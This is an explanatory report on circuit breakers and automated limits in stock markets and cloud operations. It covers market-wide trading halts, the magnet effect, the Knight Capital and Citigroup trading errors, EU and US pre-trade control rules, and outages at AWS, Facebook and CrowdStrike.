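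The first hard test came on 24 August 2015, after falls in foreign markets. The S&P 500 did not reach its 7% trigger, but exchanges halted trading in individual securities 1,278 times. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of these halts involved 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. Most of these products are funds (ETFs) that hold a basket of assets and trade like a share. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that trading paused in 302 of 1,569 ETFs, or 19.2%.

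A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its holdings because arbitrage traders buy the fund when it is cheaper than its holdings and sell the holdings. That morning, nearly half the securities inside the funds did not start trading at the New York Stock Exchange's open, partly because of safeguards against a crash. Without reliable prices for the holdings, arbitrage became risky. The SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, said some products traded at sharp discounts to the value of their assets, according to Markets Media's *August volatility draws SEC scrutiny on ETFs*.

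On this account, safeguards in one set of securities helped to cause halts in another. But delayed openings cannot explain everything, because a large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index also swung violently, although every Nasdaq stock had opened on time. About 80% of exchange-traded products had no halts. Novick, De Jesus and colleagues (2015) say in *US equity market structure*, a paper from the fund manager BlackRock, that the worst trouble was confined to the first hour and that the market functioned for most of the day.

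The repeated halts also suggest that how trading resumes affects whether a pause works. In March 2020, exchange-traded products were less likely to pause again after a market-wide halt if their exchange used a price collar that could extend the reopening auction. Nasdaq had no such extension at the time but later added one.

### China's breaker in January 2016

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016, the first trading day of the year. If the CSI 300, an index of large companies in Shanghai and Shenzhen, moved 5% from the previous close, trading stopped for 15 minutes. A move of 7% closed the market for the day. The index reached both thresholds on the first day and again on 7 January, when shares traded for only about 15 minutes in total. Regulators suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

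The two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so after the 5% halt, anyone who still wanted to sell knew that a slightly larger fall would lock them in until the next day. An advisory subcommittee to the SEC later cited evidence that selling in China had intensified as the market approached 7%. This is an example of the magnet effect, the claim that traders sell faster when a halt is near. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) lists the Chinese failure among the reasons exchanges have come to prefer brief interruptions triggered by the price of the next trade.

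The US triggers in 1997 were set up in much the same way. On 27 October they stood at 4.5% and 7.1% below the previous close, and the second ended the session. Under today's US rules, the first two levels are six percentage points apart, and only a fall of 20% closes the market for the day.

### The four American halts of March 2020

The 7% rule first halted trading during the market falls at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group recorded four halts in eight trading days.

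| Date | Time the S&P 500 reached −7% | Day's low | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 am | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 am | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 am | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 pm | −9.83% | −5.2% |

Trading stopped in more than 9,000 securities each time. After every halt, all the S&P 500 stocks reopened within 15 minutes of the scheduled time. Prices moved more from second to second than on a normal day, but they soon moved no more than on other days in that turbulent spring. The working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Its members included the exchanges that ran the halts, and it had no comparable days on which the market fell 7% without a halt.

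Three of the halts came within six minutes of the 9:30 opening, and the way the index is calculated delayed at least one of them. Until a stock has traded that day, the S&P 500 calculation uses its previous closing price, which may be badly out of date. Connault (2020), in an analysis for the stock exchange IEX, compared the index on 9 March with SPY, a fund that tracks it. SPY was down more than 7% at about 9:10, before regular trading began. The index opened down only 3.6%, because many stocks on the New York Stock Exchange had yet to trade, and took more than four minutes to catch up. Connault calculates that an index based on current prices would have triggered the halt at 9:30:01.

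The mechanism also depended on one company's calculation of one index. The working group found that calculation reliable but recommended that a separate organisation also calculate the index independently. Some members had considered using a traded fund or future as the trip signal, which would have avoided the stale prices. The group decided against this because a temporary shortage of buyers in a single product could cause a false halt.

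Fifteen minutes may not be the right length for a halt. Computers can run an auction in far less time, as Connault points out, so a long halt makes sense only if people use it. At times during the 9 March halt, many orders disappeared at once for no visible market reason, possibly because people intervened. Kodres, in *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?*, a note from MIT's Golub Center for Finance and Policy, sees more value in the time a halt gives the institutions that support trading. Clearing houses can use it to check whether their members are still creditworthy and ask them for more collateral.

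Single-stock pauses were far more common than market-wide halts. In March 2020, they affected over 28% of the stocks listed on the two main exchanges, up from 1.4% in January, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*. The SEC made the market-wide rules permanent in March 2022.

In April 2025, when new US tariffs unsettled markets, the S&P 500 fell 4.8% on the 3rd and 6.0% on the 4th, not quite enough for a halt. On 7 April the Osaka Exchange briefly stopped trading in Japanese index futures, and South Korea's exchange suspended automated program selling for five minutes.

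### The magnet effect

The prospect of a trading halt can contribute to the fall that the halt is supposed to interrupt. Investors who need to sell today have a reason to hurry if trading may soon stop, and if many do, their sales can push the price to a threshold that it might not otherwise have reached. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam, a finance professor, set out this argument in a 1994 model. His later review for the UK government, *Stock market circuit breakers*, adds that traders may also move their orders, and the volatility, to a market that is still open.

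In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing reach a similar result with a model that involves no panic. The model has two groups of investors, and the more optimistic group borrows to buy shares. While the market is open, optimists can sell as prices fall and repay their loans. Nobody can sell during a halt, so the optimists have to pay off their debts before it begins. They do this by selling to the pessimists, so the price when the halt begins is one that pessimists will accept. Investors anticipate this lower price as the market nears the threshold, which makes prices more volatile and the halt more likely. In the basic model, the market stays shut for the rest of the day, so the model fits China's 7% level better than a 15-minute pause.

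Other models support halts. In Greenwald and Stein's 1991 model, well-informed buyers stay away from a fast-falling market because they cannot tell what price their orders will get. A pause that collects orders and executes them together can bring these buyers back. Theory therefore does not settle whether halts help, because that depends on whether worried sellers or hesitant buyers matter more on the day.

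Laboratory evidence supports the magnet effect. Subrahmanyam cites a 2001 experiment by Ackert, Church and Jayaraman in which participants traded faster as the price neared a trigger. Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret, partly because market-wide halts are rare. Sifat and Mohamad found mixed results across the literature. They note that many early studies used daily prices, which cannot show what happened in the minutes before a halt.

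On 27 October 1997, circuit breakers halted trading twice in one afternoon, so trading before each halt can be compared. At 1:59 pm the Dow came within seven points of the 350-point fall that would trigger the first halt, but then recovered about 70 points, and trading volume did not surge before the halt at 2:36. After trading resumed, S&P 500 stocks fell by 0.10% a minute, compared with 0.03% a minute before the halt. The gap between buying and selling prices also widened to about 0.46%, roughly 1.5 times the gap on the comparison day. Nearly all the firms that the SEC interviewed reported a strong pull towards the 550-point level, which would end the session.

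Even so, the fall did not steadily accelerate towards that level. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets thought one event was not enough to prove a magnet effect, since the market was volatile anyway. Several firms' automated trading programs could not have contributed to such an effect. Their models did not account for halts, and the firms had no time to change them that afternoon, so the programs kept selling at the same pace.

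Specialists also disagree about March 2020. Kodres observed that prices fell faster as they neared 7% and judged that the magnet effect was "in play". But much of the index's apparent rush towards the threshold on 9 March occurred because its calculation had lagged behind falls that had already happened. On 16 March the index reached the threshold within about a second of the opening, leaving almost no time for anyone to react to it. The midday halt of 18 March is a fairer test of the magnet effect, because the market had been falling gradually for two hours.

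The exchanges' working group found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. On 11 March the S&P 500 fell 6.07% before turning back, and on 16 March it stopped less than a percentage point short of the 13% level. These near misses are evidence against a strong magnet effect. The group also argued that because prices kept falling after each halt, they had not been drawn to 7% in particular. This argument is less persuasive, because a market can have good reasons to fall 9% and still reach 7% sooner because traders expect a halt. The group drew no conclusion about the 20% level, which no market fall had yet tested.

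The most detailed defence of the 2020 halts is a study published in May 2022 by the World Federation of Exchanges, a trade group. It used second-by-second trades and quotes for the smallest companies in the S&P 500 and others just too small for the index. Before the halts, traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading, whereas a magnet effect would have made them hurry. Afterwards, on average, returns stabilised and selling pressure eased. But the gap between buying and selling prices widened after the halts, according to Investment Executive. Global Trading adds that the firms that normally stand ready to trade became more reluctant to do so than after single-stock pauses.

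Index membership apparently made no difference, but comparing companies inside and outside the index cannot show what the halts did, because they stopped trading in both groups. Prices might have settled without them. Lee, Ready and Seguin tried to solve this problem for halts in single stocks in a 1994 study, which Subrahmanyam describes. They matched each halt with a similar price move in the same stock when trading had continued. Volume was higher for three days after the halts, and volatility was higher for one day, so the halts did not seem to calm trading. However, most of them came before important news or when orders were badly unbalanced, and the matching may not have accounted for that.

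The evidence for a magnet effect is strongest where the next threshold is close and would end the day's trading, as in New York in 1997 and China in 2016. It is much weaker for a 15-minute pause when the next threshold is far below.

### Orders and trades that a halt leaves in place

A trading halt applies to sensible and faulty orders alike. During the 15-minute halts of March 2020, most exchanges kept accepting new orders, which waited for the reopening. A malfunctioning program could therefore have kept adding orders to the queue throughout a halt, unless its owner noticed and cancelled them.

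Halts also take time to reach every market. The CME, where the index futures trade, did not receive the automatic halt messages. Its staff learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped trading manually about a minute later, after about 4,400 contracts had traded. The CME let those trades stand. A halt does not itself cancel any trades, even those made at absurd prices just before it. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 late trades under separate rules on obvious errors.

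The market-wide rule also applies only during regular trading hours. In *Market-wide circuit breakers*, the trading firm Optiver has called for coordinated halts before the opening as well. The trigger measures the whole market's fall, not any one firm's trading. Each firm therefore needs its own limits, because it can ruin itself while the S&P 500 barely moves. Knight Capital nearly did so in 2012, when it sent unintended orders for 45 minutes.

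## Knight Capital: 45 minutes of unintended orders

Knight Capital was a broker in Jersey City that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. When the market opened at 9:30 am on 1 August 2012, one of its programs began making trades that no customer had ordered. Over 45 minutes, it traded more than 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight eventually lost over $460 million. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) gives the fullest account. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

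Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. Their effects on an index would have largely cancelled out, so a market-wide halt could hardly have helped. But in 37 of the companies, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight's trades made up over half the volume.

### How the old code came back

The program was an order router called SMARS, which split customers' orders, known as parent orders, into smaller child orders and sent them to exchanges. An older function in the router, Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the count to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg, which would now keep sending child orders indefinitely if anything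 switched it on.

In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg. It reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once activated Power Peg. On 27 July Knight began installing the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one and nobody noticed. Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check the installation.

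On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the flag activated Power Peg on the eighth server. That server began sending child orders in rapid sequence, no matter how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were filled but did not pass this to the router. The 212 small customer orders produced about 4 million trades, or nearly 19,000 each.

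Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Undoing a recent change is often a sensible first response to a software failure, but here it brought Power Peg back on those servers too, and further customer orders triggered it.

### Why Knight's safeguards did not act

The first warnings were 97 emails that an internal system sent to a group of Knight staff between about 8:01 am and the market opening at 9:30. The emails named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Orders meant for trading before the opening had triggered them. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them to diagnose the problem afterwards.

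Several of Knight's systems checked for erroneous orders, but only before the orders reached the router. The 212 parent orders were genuine, so these checks had no errors to detect. The error arose inside the router, and Knight had no adequate check between the router and the exchanges. The SEC suggested a simple check that compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it.

Knight had a price limit on child orders that stopped the router from buying at more than 9.5% above the best market price at the time the parent order arrived, or selling at more than 9.5% below it. The limit did not cap the number of shares the router could trade within that range. It also did not cover orders, including the 212, that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction.

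The remaining safeguard was staff watching PMON, Knight's main risk-monitoring tool, which displayed the firm's positions after its trades went through. Senior staff saw a large volume of positions accumulating at the opening. But PMON generated no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so a viewer had to know each limit to realise that Knight had exceeded it. It also lagged when trading was heavy, which made its reports inaccurate. The runaway orders added to that trading and so helped make PMON less reliable for staff trying to understand the fault.

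### The $2 million limit

The unwanted trades went into what Knight called the 33 Account, which temporarily held positions that its systems could not match to a customer's order. Knight had given this account a gross position limit of $2 million, which applied to the combined value of shares owned and shares owed. By the end, the gross position was about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. The limit had no effect because Knight had not connected it to the software that sent orders. Staff were supposed to remember the limit while they looked at PMON.

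The SEC's order does not give the position minute by minute, but its totals allow a rough estimate of when a connected limit would have been triggered. Spread evenly over 45 minutes, $6.65 billion is about $2.5 million a second, so the router would have reached the $2 million limit in less than one second. The pace was probably slower at first, when only one server was running Power Peg. At a tenth of the average pace, reaching the limit would have taken about eight seconds.

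Knight might have found a $2 million block too tight for everyday use, since the account held positions from several sources, so the table also includes higher limits. The table assumes that the position grew evenly and that Knight lost about 6.9% of every dollar it held.

| Connected limit on the gross position | Time until it stops the router | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $140,000 |
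| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| $500 million | 3 minutes 23 seconds | $35 million |
| $1 billion | 6 minutes 46 seconds | $69 million |
| None | 45 minutes | $460 million |

The estimated losses for the lower limits are probably too high, because smaller trades would have moved prices less. Even a $1 billion limit would have prevented most of the damage. A limit on the net position, which subtracts shares owed from shares owned, would have been much less effective. Knight's net position at the end was about $350 million, so a net limit of $500 million might never have tripped.

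A connected limit would also have needed to stop the right orders. The 33 Account collected positions from many sources, so staff could not quickly tell which system was producing them. Blocking every order from Knight would have ended the losses but also shut out customers of a firm that did a tenth of the country's share trading. Blocking only the router would have been less disruptive, though the router handled at least 1% of US share trading. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies in one trading group, triggered when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

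### The Market Access Rule

US rules already required the connection that Knight lacked. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to comply in stages during 2011. It applies to brokers with direct access to exchanges and covers their customers' trading and their own.

The rule requires automatic controls that are "reasonably designed" to stop certain orders before they reach the exchange. These are orders that would take a customer, or the broker as a whole, past a preset credit or capital threshold, and erroneous orders, such as those with an implausible price or size or apparent duplicates. PMON could not meet this requirement, however closely staff watched it, because it showed positions only after the trades had happened.

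The controls must also be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions, according to the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). Some customers direct their own trading under a broker's identity. If the broker relied on a customer's software to check those orders, one fault in that software could both produce bad orders and let them through.

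Each year the broker must review its controls, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, but because of a drafting error it said only that the firm had "processes" to comply. More seriously, the staff who carried out the review had largely listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight had also missed a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used data from a disaster-recovery test to generate live quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not ask whether other systems could also send erroneous orders.

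Knight paid a $12 million penalty, about as much as it had lost every 70 seconds during the 45 minutes. The SEC (2013) said the case was its first enforcement action under the market access rule. In July 2013 Knight's parent company combined with GETCO, another trading firm, to form KCG Holdings.

### Kill functions and throttles in EU rules

The US rule mostly states what a broker's controls must achieve. The EU's equivalent, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6, also lists the mechanisms. It requires firms that trade by algorithm to have price limits, maximum order sizes and values, and a ceiling on the number of messages they send to exchanges. Orders count towards these limits as soon as the firm sends them, whereas Knight's position limits had left out orders still waiting to trade.

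RTS 6 also requires a kill function, which lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. The firm must be able to identify the algorithm and the trader or client behind each order, which is the information Knight's staff lacked. According to guidance from the European Securities and Markets Authority, a single decision should be enough to withdraw every order. But a kill function cannot reverse completed trades, and someone has to decide to use it. On 1 August Knight had no procedures for when its technology staff should disconnect a faulty system. Without such procedures, staff with a kill function might still have spent the 45 minutes looking for the bug.

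The regulation's "repeated automated execution throttle" counts how many times a trading strategy has been applied and disables the system after a set number, even if nobody has noticed a problem. The system stays off until a designated employee turns it back on. Despite its name, the throttle is a circuit breaker, not a rate limit. If Knight had allowed at most 100 trades for each of its 212 parent orders, the router could have made no more than 21,200 trades, about 0.5% of the actual number. Since the average trade was for about 100 shares, a small investor's order would rarely have needed 100 trades.

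Staff must also receive alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. Knight lost an average of about $850,000 every five seconds, so an alert within that time would have been fast enough, and the time people took to respond would have mattered far more.

The FCA Handbook's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* reproduces a separate EU standard that requires trading venues to limit the number of orders each member sends per second. Because the venue applies the limit, a bug in a member's software cannot switch it off. However, each venue counts only the orders it receives, and a router such as Knight's spreads its orders over several venues.

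These rules all let firms choose their own thresholds, so a firm can formally comply while setting a limit far too high to be useful.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London broker meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The order-entry screen had one field for the value of the trade and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth more than $7,000, so this created a basket of orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) describe what happened next.

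The trader checked the value before proceeding, but a price feed was unavailable, and the software had substituted a price of −1. Multiplied by 58 million units, this gave −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale of $58 million. The missing market data also weakened a second check, a warning for baskets over $100 million. The warning appeared, but it showed "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found" instead of the basket's value.

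Citigroup's software had hard blocks, which cancelled an order and which the trader could not override, and soft blocks, which displayed a warning that the trader could dismiss. The basket produced 711 messages, 65 of them from hard blocks, in a single pop-up window that showed 18 lines at a time. The trader overrode all the soft warnings without scrolling through the list. A final confirmation window then showed the correct value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

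The hard blocks cancelled any order in an individual stock that was worth more than $2 billion or was for more than 200 million shares, which removed $248 billion from the basket. But most of the orders were below both limits, and no hard block applied to the basket's total value. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a block since 2013, with a limit of $4 billion by 2022. The FCA concluded that the same block in London would have cancelled the entire basket.

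| What happened to the orders | Number of stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the execution system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still available to sell at cancellation | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The orders went to an algorithm that divides a large sale into small pieces and spreads them over the day to limit the effect on the price. It started at 8:56:40 am, and the trader cancelled the sale at 9:10:30. By then, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1% of the $189 billion that the algorithm had received. A leading European share index fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the start, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

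The algorithm sold gradually to get a good price, and this pace also acted as a rate limit. Automatic suspensions reduced the sales too. Most of the suspension alerts concerned orders generating messages too quickly. Another control suspended sales of a stock if its price moved 15% from its level when the order arrived, but this caught only eight orders. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and did not review it until after the incident. If the trader had not cancelled, the algorithm could have kept selling the remaining $24.6 billion for the rest of the day.

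Citigroup's monitoring teams did not stop the sale. The team that usually watched these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders. As European markets fell, that desk called colleagues and checked news services to find out why. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts, and that team sent its first email about the problem 20 minutes after the cancellation. The trader discovered the mistake at 9:07, when a risk screen showed a large and growing short position, and needed several attempts over the next three and a half minutes to cancel the sale.

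The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million. Within two weeks of the incident, the firm had added a $4 billion hard block on baskets in London, cut its single-stock limit from $2 billion to $250 million, and returned the price control to 5%. The basket limit is still almost 70 times the $58 million the trader meant to sell, so the tighter single-stock limits matter more for moderate-sized mistakes.

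The PRA had been criticising Citigroup's trading controls since 2018. In May of that year, an exchange rejected a Citigroup order to buy 3.5 million shares because it exceeded the exchange's €20 million limit per order. Staff split it into two smaller orders and sent the first, for 2 million shares, with no price limit. They had not noticed that the exchange had also rejected a matching sell order. The purchase pushed up the closing price, the shares fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. Splitting large orders was normal practice, so the exchange's limit on order size did little to restrict the total.

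### Findings from 2025 and 2026

In 2024, European regulators reviewed firms' pre-trade controls to follow up on a sudden fall in Nordic share prices that coincided with Citigroup's error. Most firms had such controls, but their practices were "often divergent and not always robust", according to the regulator's announcement, published in Mondo Visione's *ESMA Finds Convergence Opportunities For Pre-Trade Controls* (2025).

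ESMA's later *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) treats hard blocks as mandatory and soft blocks as a strongly recommended addition. A limit that a trader or trading desk can override does not count as a hard block, and traders should not be able to avoid a hard block by splitting up the blocked order. ESMA recommends that soft blocks require traders to take an active step to proceed, such as retyping the order's details. That might have caught Citigroup's error, although someone who misunderstands a field could make the same mistake when retyping it.

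In its non-binding briefing, ESMA also expects firms to check the cumulative total of child orders against the parent order, to prevent loops in the algorithm that executes them. Power Peg lost a very similar check in 2005. Firms should also test their controls and record how often each one is triggered, which would help them find thresholds that have become too loose.

In Britain, the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and many ran them on an internal server that blocked any order breaching a limit. But some firms had not clearly documented who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff understood them poorly. The FCA required two of the firms to attest that they were making improvements, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls*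 (2025).

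## Cloud operations: limits on how fast automated tools can act

Cloud companies rent out computing power, storage and other services over the internet. They run too many machines to manage by hand, so software adds servers, removes faulty ones and sends out new settings, often to every data centre within seconds. A mistake can spread just as fast. After large outages, these companies usually explain publicly what went wrong and which limits they have since added.

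### The software circuit breaker

Online services depend on one another, so one stalled service can disable others. A program ties up memory and processing capacity while it waits for an answer, and if enough calls are waiting, it can no longer serve its own users. Programmers often make this worse by having the program retry immediately. Nygard points out in the 2008 slides *Failure Comes in Flavors* that such faults often last for minutes or even hours. An immediate retry will therefore probably fail too, and if the service is overloaded, it will add to the load.

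Michael Nygard, a software engineer, popularised a remedy in his book *Release It!* (2007). The programmer wraps the risky call in a circuit breaker, a small piece of code with three states. The states are named as in electrical circuits, where a closed switch lets current through.

- **Closed:** Calls go through to the service. Each failure adds one to a counter, and a success sets the counter back to zero. When the counter reaches a threshold, the breaker opens.
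- **Open:** Every call fails immediately, without reaching the service. This lasts for a cooling-off period.
- **Half-open:** The next call goes through as a trial. If it succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the breaker opens for another cooling-off period.

The sample code in Fowler's *Circuit Breaker* (2014) sets the threshold at five failures. Suppose the shop's refund program looks up an order every two seconds, each lookup times out after one second, and the breaker uses Fowler's threshold and a 30-second cooling-off period. Now suppose the service that holds the order records stalls.

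| Time | Calls from the refund program | Failures in a row | Breaker afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Call succeeds | 0 | Closed |
| 2 s | Call times out | 1 | Closed |
| 4 s | Call succeeds | 0 | Closed |
| 6 to 14 s | Five calls time out | 5 | Open from 15 s |
| 16 to 44 s | Breaker rejects 15 calls | 5 | Open |
| 46 s | Trial call times out | 6 | Open again from 47 s |
| 48 to 76 s | Breaker rejects 15 calls | 6 | Open |
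| 78 s | Trial call succeeds | 0 | Closed |

Between 6 and 76 seconds, the program attempted 36 calls, of which only six reached the stalled service. Without the breaker, all 36 would have reached it, or 144 if the program had immediately retried each failed call three times.

Real breakers are usually more elaborate. Fowler suggests tripping on a failure rate, such as 50%, or using a lower threshold for refused connections than for timeouts. In Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern*, the breaker closes only after several trial calls in a row succeed. None of these repairs the service, which still needs a restart or some other fix.

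A software circuit breaker protects a struggling service from further calls and spares callers a long wait. It does not check whether a call was in scope. If the refund program deletes a thousand order records by mistake and the service carries out each deletion promptly, the breaker counts a thousand successes and stays closed. It would also have counted Knight Capital's 4 million unwanted trades as successes.

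The breaker can even weaken a gate. While it is open, the refund program cannot look up orders, so its programmers have to decide what happens to refunds. If the program pays them anyway, they go out without the shop's main check. Fowler suggests queuing work such as credit card authorisation until the service recovers, which avoids this problem but delays the work.

### Amazon S3 in 2017: a pace limit and a floor

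On 28 February 2017 an AWS employee accidentally disabled S3, the company's storage service for websites and apps, in the Northern Virginia region. S3's billing system was running slowly, and at 9:37 am Pacific time the employee, who was authorised and following an established procedure, ran a command to remove a few servers. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region*, the employee entered one of the inputs incorrectly, and the tool carried out the command as entered, removing more servers than intended. The removed servers also supported the index, which records the location of every stored object in the region, and the system that allocates space for new objects.

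AWS had designed S3 to lose significant capacity with little effect on customers, but this loss was so large that both systems needed a full restart, which AWS had not done in its larger regions for many years. S3 could not serve requests during the restart. Customers could start reading files again at 12:26 pm, and normal service returned at 1:54 pm, more than four hours after the command. For the first two hours, AWS could not update the individual entries on its public status page because the tool for editing them depended on S3.

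AWS then changed the removal tool to remove capacity more slowly and to block any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum required capacity. For example, if a subsystem has 1,000 servers and needs 700 to work, an employee who types 600 instead of 6 can't take it below 700.

With only a pace limit of ten servers a minute, the subsystem stays at or above its minimum for 30 minutes. Anyone who notices in that time can stop the command before customers are affected, but if nobody does, all 600 servers are removed within an hour. With only a floor of 700 servers, the tool removes 300 at once and blocks the removal of the other 300. The subsystem keeps working even if nobody is watching, but it has no spare capacity for the next failure.

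A floor is also safer than a cap on removals. If 200 of the 1,000 servers are already out for repair, a cap of 300 removals would let the subsystem fall to 500. A floor of 700 would allow only 100 more removals, because it takes into account the servers already out.

The minimum has to be correct, though, and has to be raised as a service grows. It also has to apply to each subsystem separately. The employee in 2017 was trying to remove servers from one S3 subsystem and damaged two others, so a minimum for S3's total number of servers might not have helped.

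Other operators use similar limits. Schulman and Perot (2018), in slides from a conference for engineers who run large online services, describe a tool that can send at most 1% of one kind of equipment in each data centre for decommissioning per hour. Left unattended, the tool could still remove 24% of that equipment in a day and all of it in just over four days. They also describe a 5% limit on how many machines in a data centre can be rebooting at once, which works more like a minimum on available capacity, and "automatic braking", which stops further approvals if recent ones have caused trouble.

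### AWS in October 2025: health checks that withdrew working servers

Much of the software that removes servers acts automatically. A load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, regularly sends each server a test called a health check and removes any server that fails. On 20 October 2025, health checks at AWS led load balancers to remove servers that were working normally.

The trouble had begun at 11:48 pm Pacific time the night before, in the software that updates the network addresses of DynamoDB, an AWS database service. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* explains that three copies of this software ran independently. Before applying a new list of addresses, each copy checked once that its list was newer than the previous one. One copy ran so slowly that its list was long out of date by the time it reached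 DynamoDB's main regional address, but the copy had already done its check, so it overwrote a newer list. Another copy, which was clearing out old lists, then deleted the outdated list while it was in use, and the address stopped working.

AWS restored the addresses by 2:25 am. By then, the system that manages its rented servers had lost its registrations with many of the physical machines. It tried to renew them all, but this took so long that registrations timed out before it could finish, and each failure added more work to the queue. At 4:14 am engineers began to throttle incoming requests and restart parts of the system, which had caught up by 5:28. The rate limit helped end this part of the outage, although AWS rejected some customer requests.

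New servers could now start, but the settings that connected them to the network arrived late. The health-check system put these servers into use anyway, removed them when they failed a check and restored them when they passed the next. This repeated switching overloaded the system and delayed its checks. The delays triggered an automatic failover, which withdrew capacity from load balancers that spanned several groups of data centres. This left some customers with too few servers for their traffic. Some of AWS's own systems went further and shut down servers after failed checks, while replacements were hard to start.

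AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 am. Engineers turned off the automatic failover at 9:36 am, which brought all the healthy capacity back into service, and turned it on again at 2:09 pm.

Withdrawing a server that fails its health check makes sense when one server in a hundred fails. If half of them fail within a few minutes, the fault may well lie in the checks or the network, and withdrawing every server would do more harm than leaving a few broken ones in use. AWS announced a "velocity control mechanism" to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed checks cause a failover, but did not give the threshold or say whether the limit applies per minute or in total. The difference matters because a per-minute limit would have had to be very low to protect customers for the 2 hours and 44 minutes engineers took from detection to turning off the failover.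 Either kind of limit also keeps some dead servers in use for longer when a whole group of data centres really does fail.

### Facebook and CrowdStrike: faulty checks with no effective limit behind them

Facebook lost its entire network on 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance on the backbone that links its data centres. A command meant to assess the backbone's available capacity instead took down all its connections. Facebook had a tool that audited such commands and should have stopped this one, but a bug in the tool let it through (Facebook, 2021).

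An automatic response then cut Facebook off from the rest of the internet. According to Communications of the ACM, the company's DNS servers, which other computers use to find its sites, could no longer reach the data centres, so they withdrew the routes to themselves. The servers still worked, but nobody outside could reach them. Data Center Dynamics put the outage at seven hours and reported that employees could not enter their offices or use the company's security login, which slowed the repair.

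The audit tool was meant to block harmful commands, and since one command took down every connection, there was no effective limit to contain the damage when the tool failed. A rule that at least half the backbone's links must stay up would have contained the mistake, provided it did not rely on the audit tool's code. Facebook has not explained the bug, and a spokesperson told Communications of the ACM that the company had nothing further to share.

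CrowdStrike, a security company, has published much more about its own faulty gate. Its Falcon software includes a sensor that runs partly in the kernel, the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike frequently sends the sensors small content updates describing new attack techniques, and a program called the Content Validator checks each one before release. On 19 July 2024 the validator passed an update that crashed more than 8 million Windows computers, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

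CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crash to a mismatch in the number of input values. The validator compared updates with a definition that listed 21 values, but the sensor supplied only 20. The July update was the first to require the sensor to examine the 21st. When the sensor tried to read that value, it read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

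Several earlier tests had missed the same mismatch because the test files and the four earlier updates of this type had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to read the missing value. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists the initial testing, trust in the validator and those successful updates among the reasons for releasing the new update. None of these had tested the part that failed, although they looked like separate pieces of evidence.

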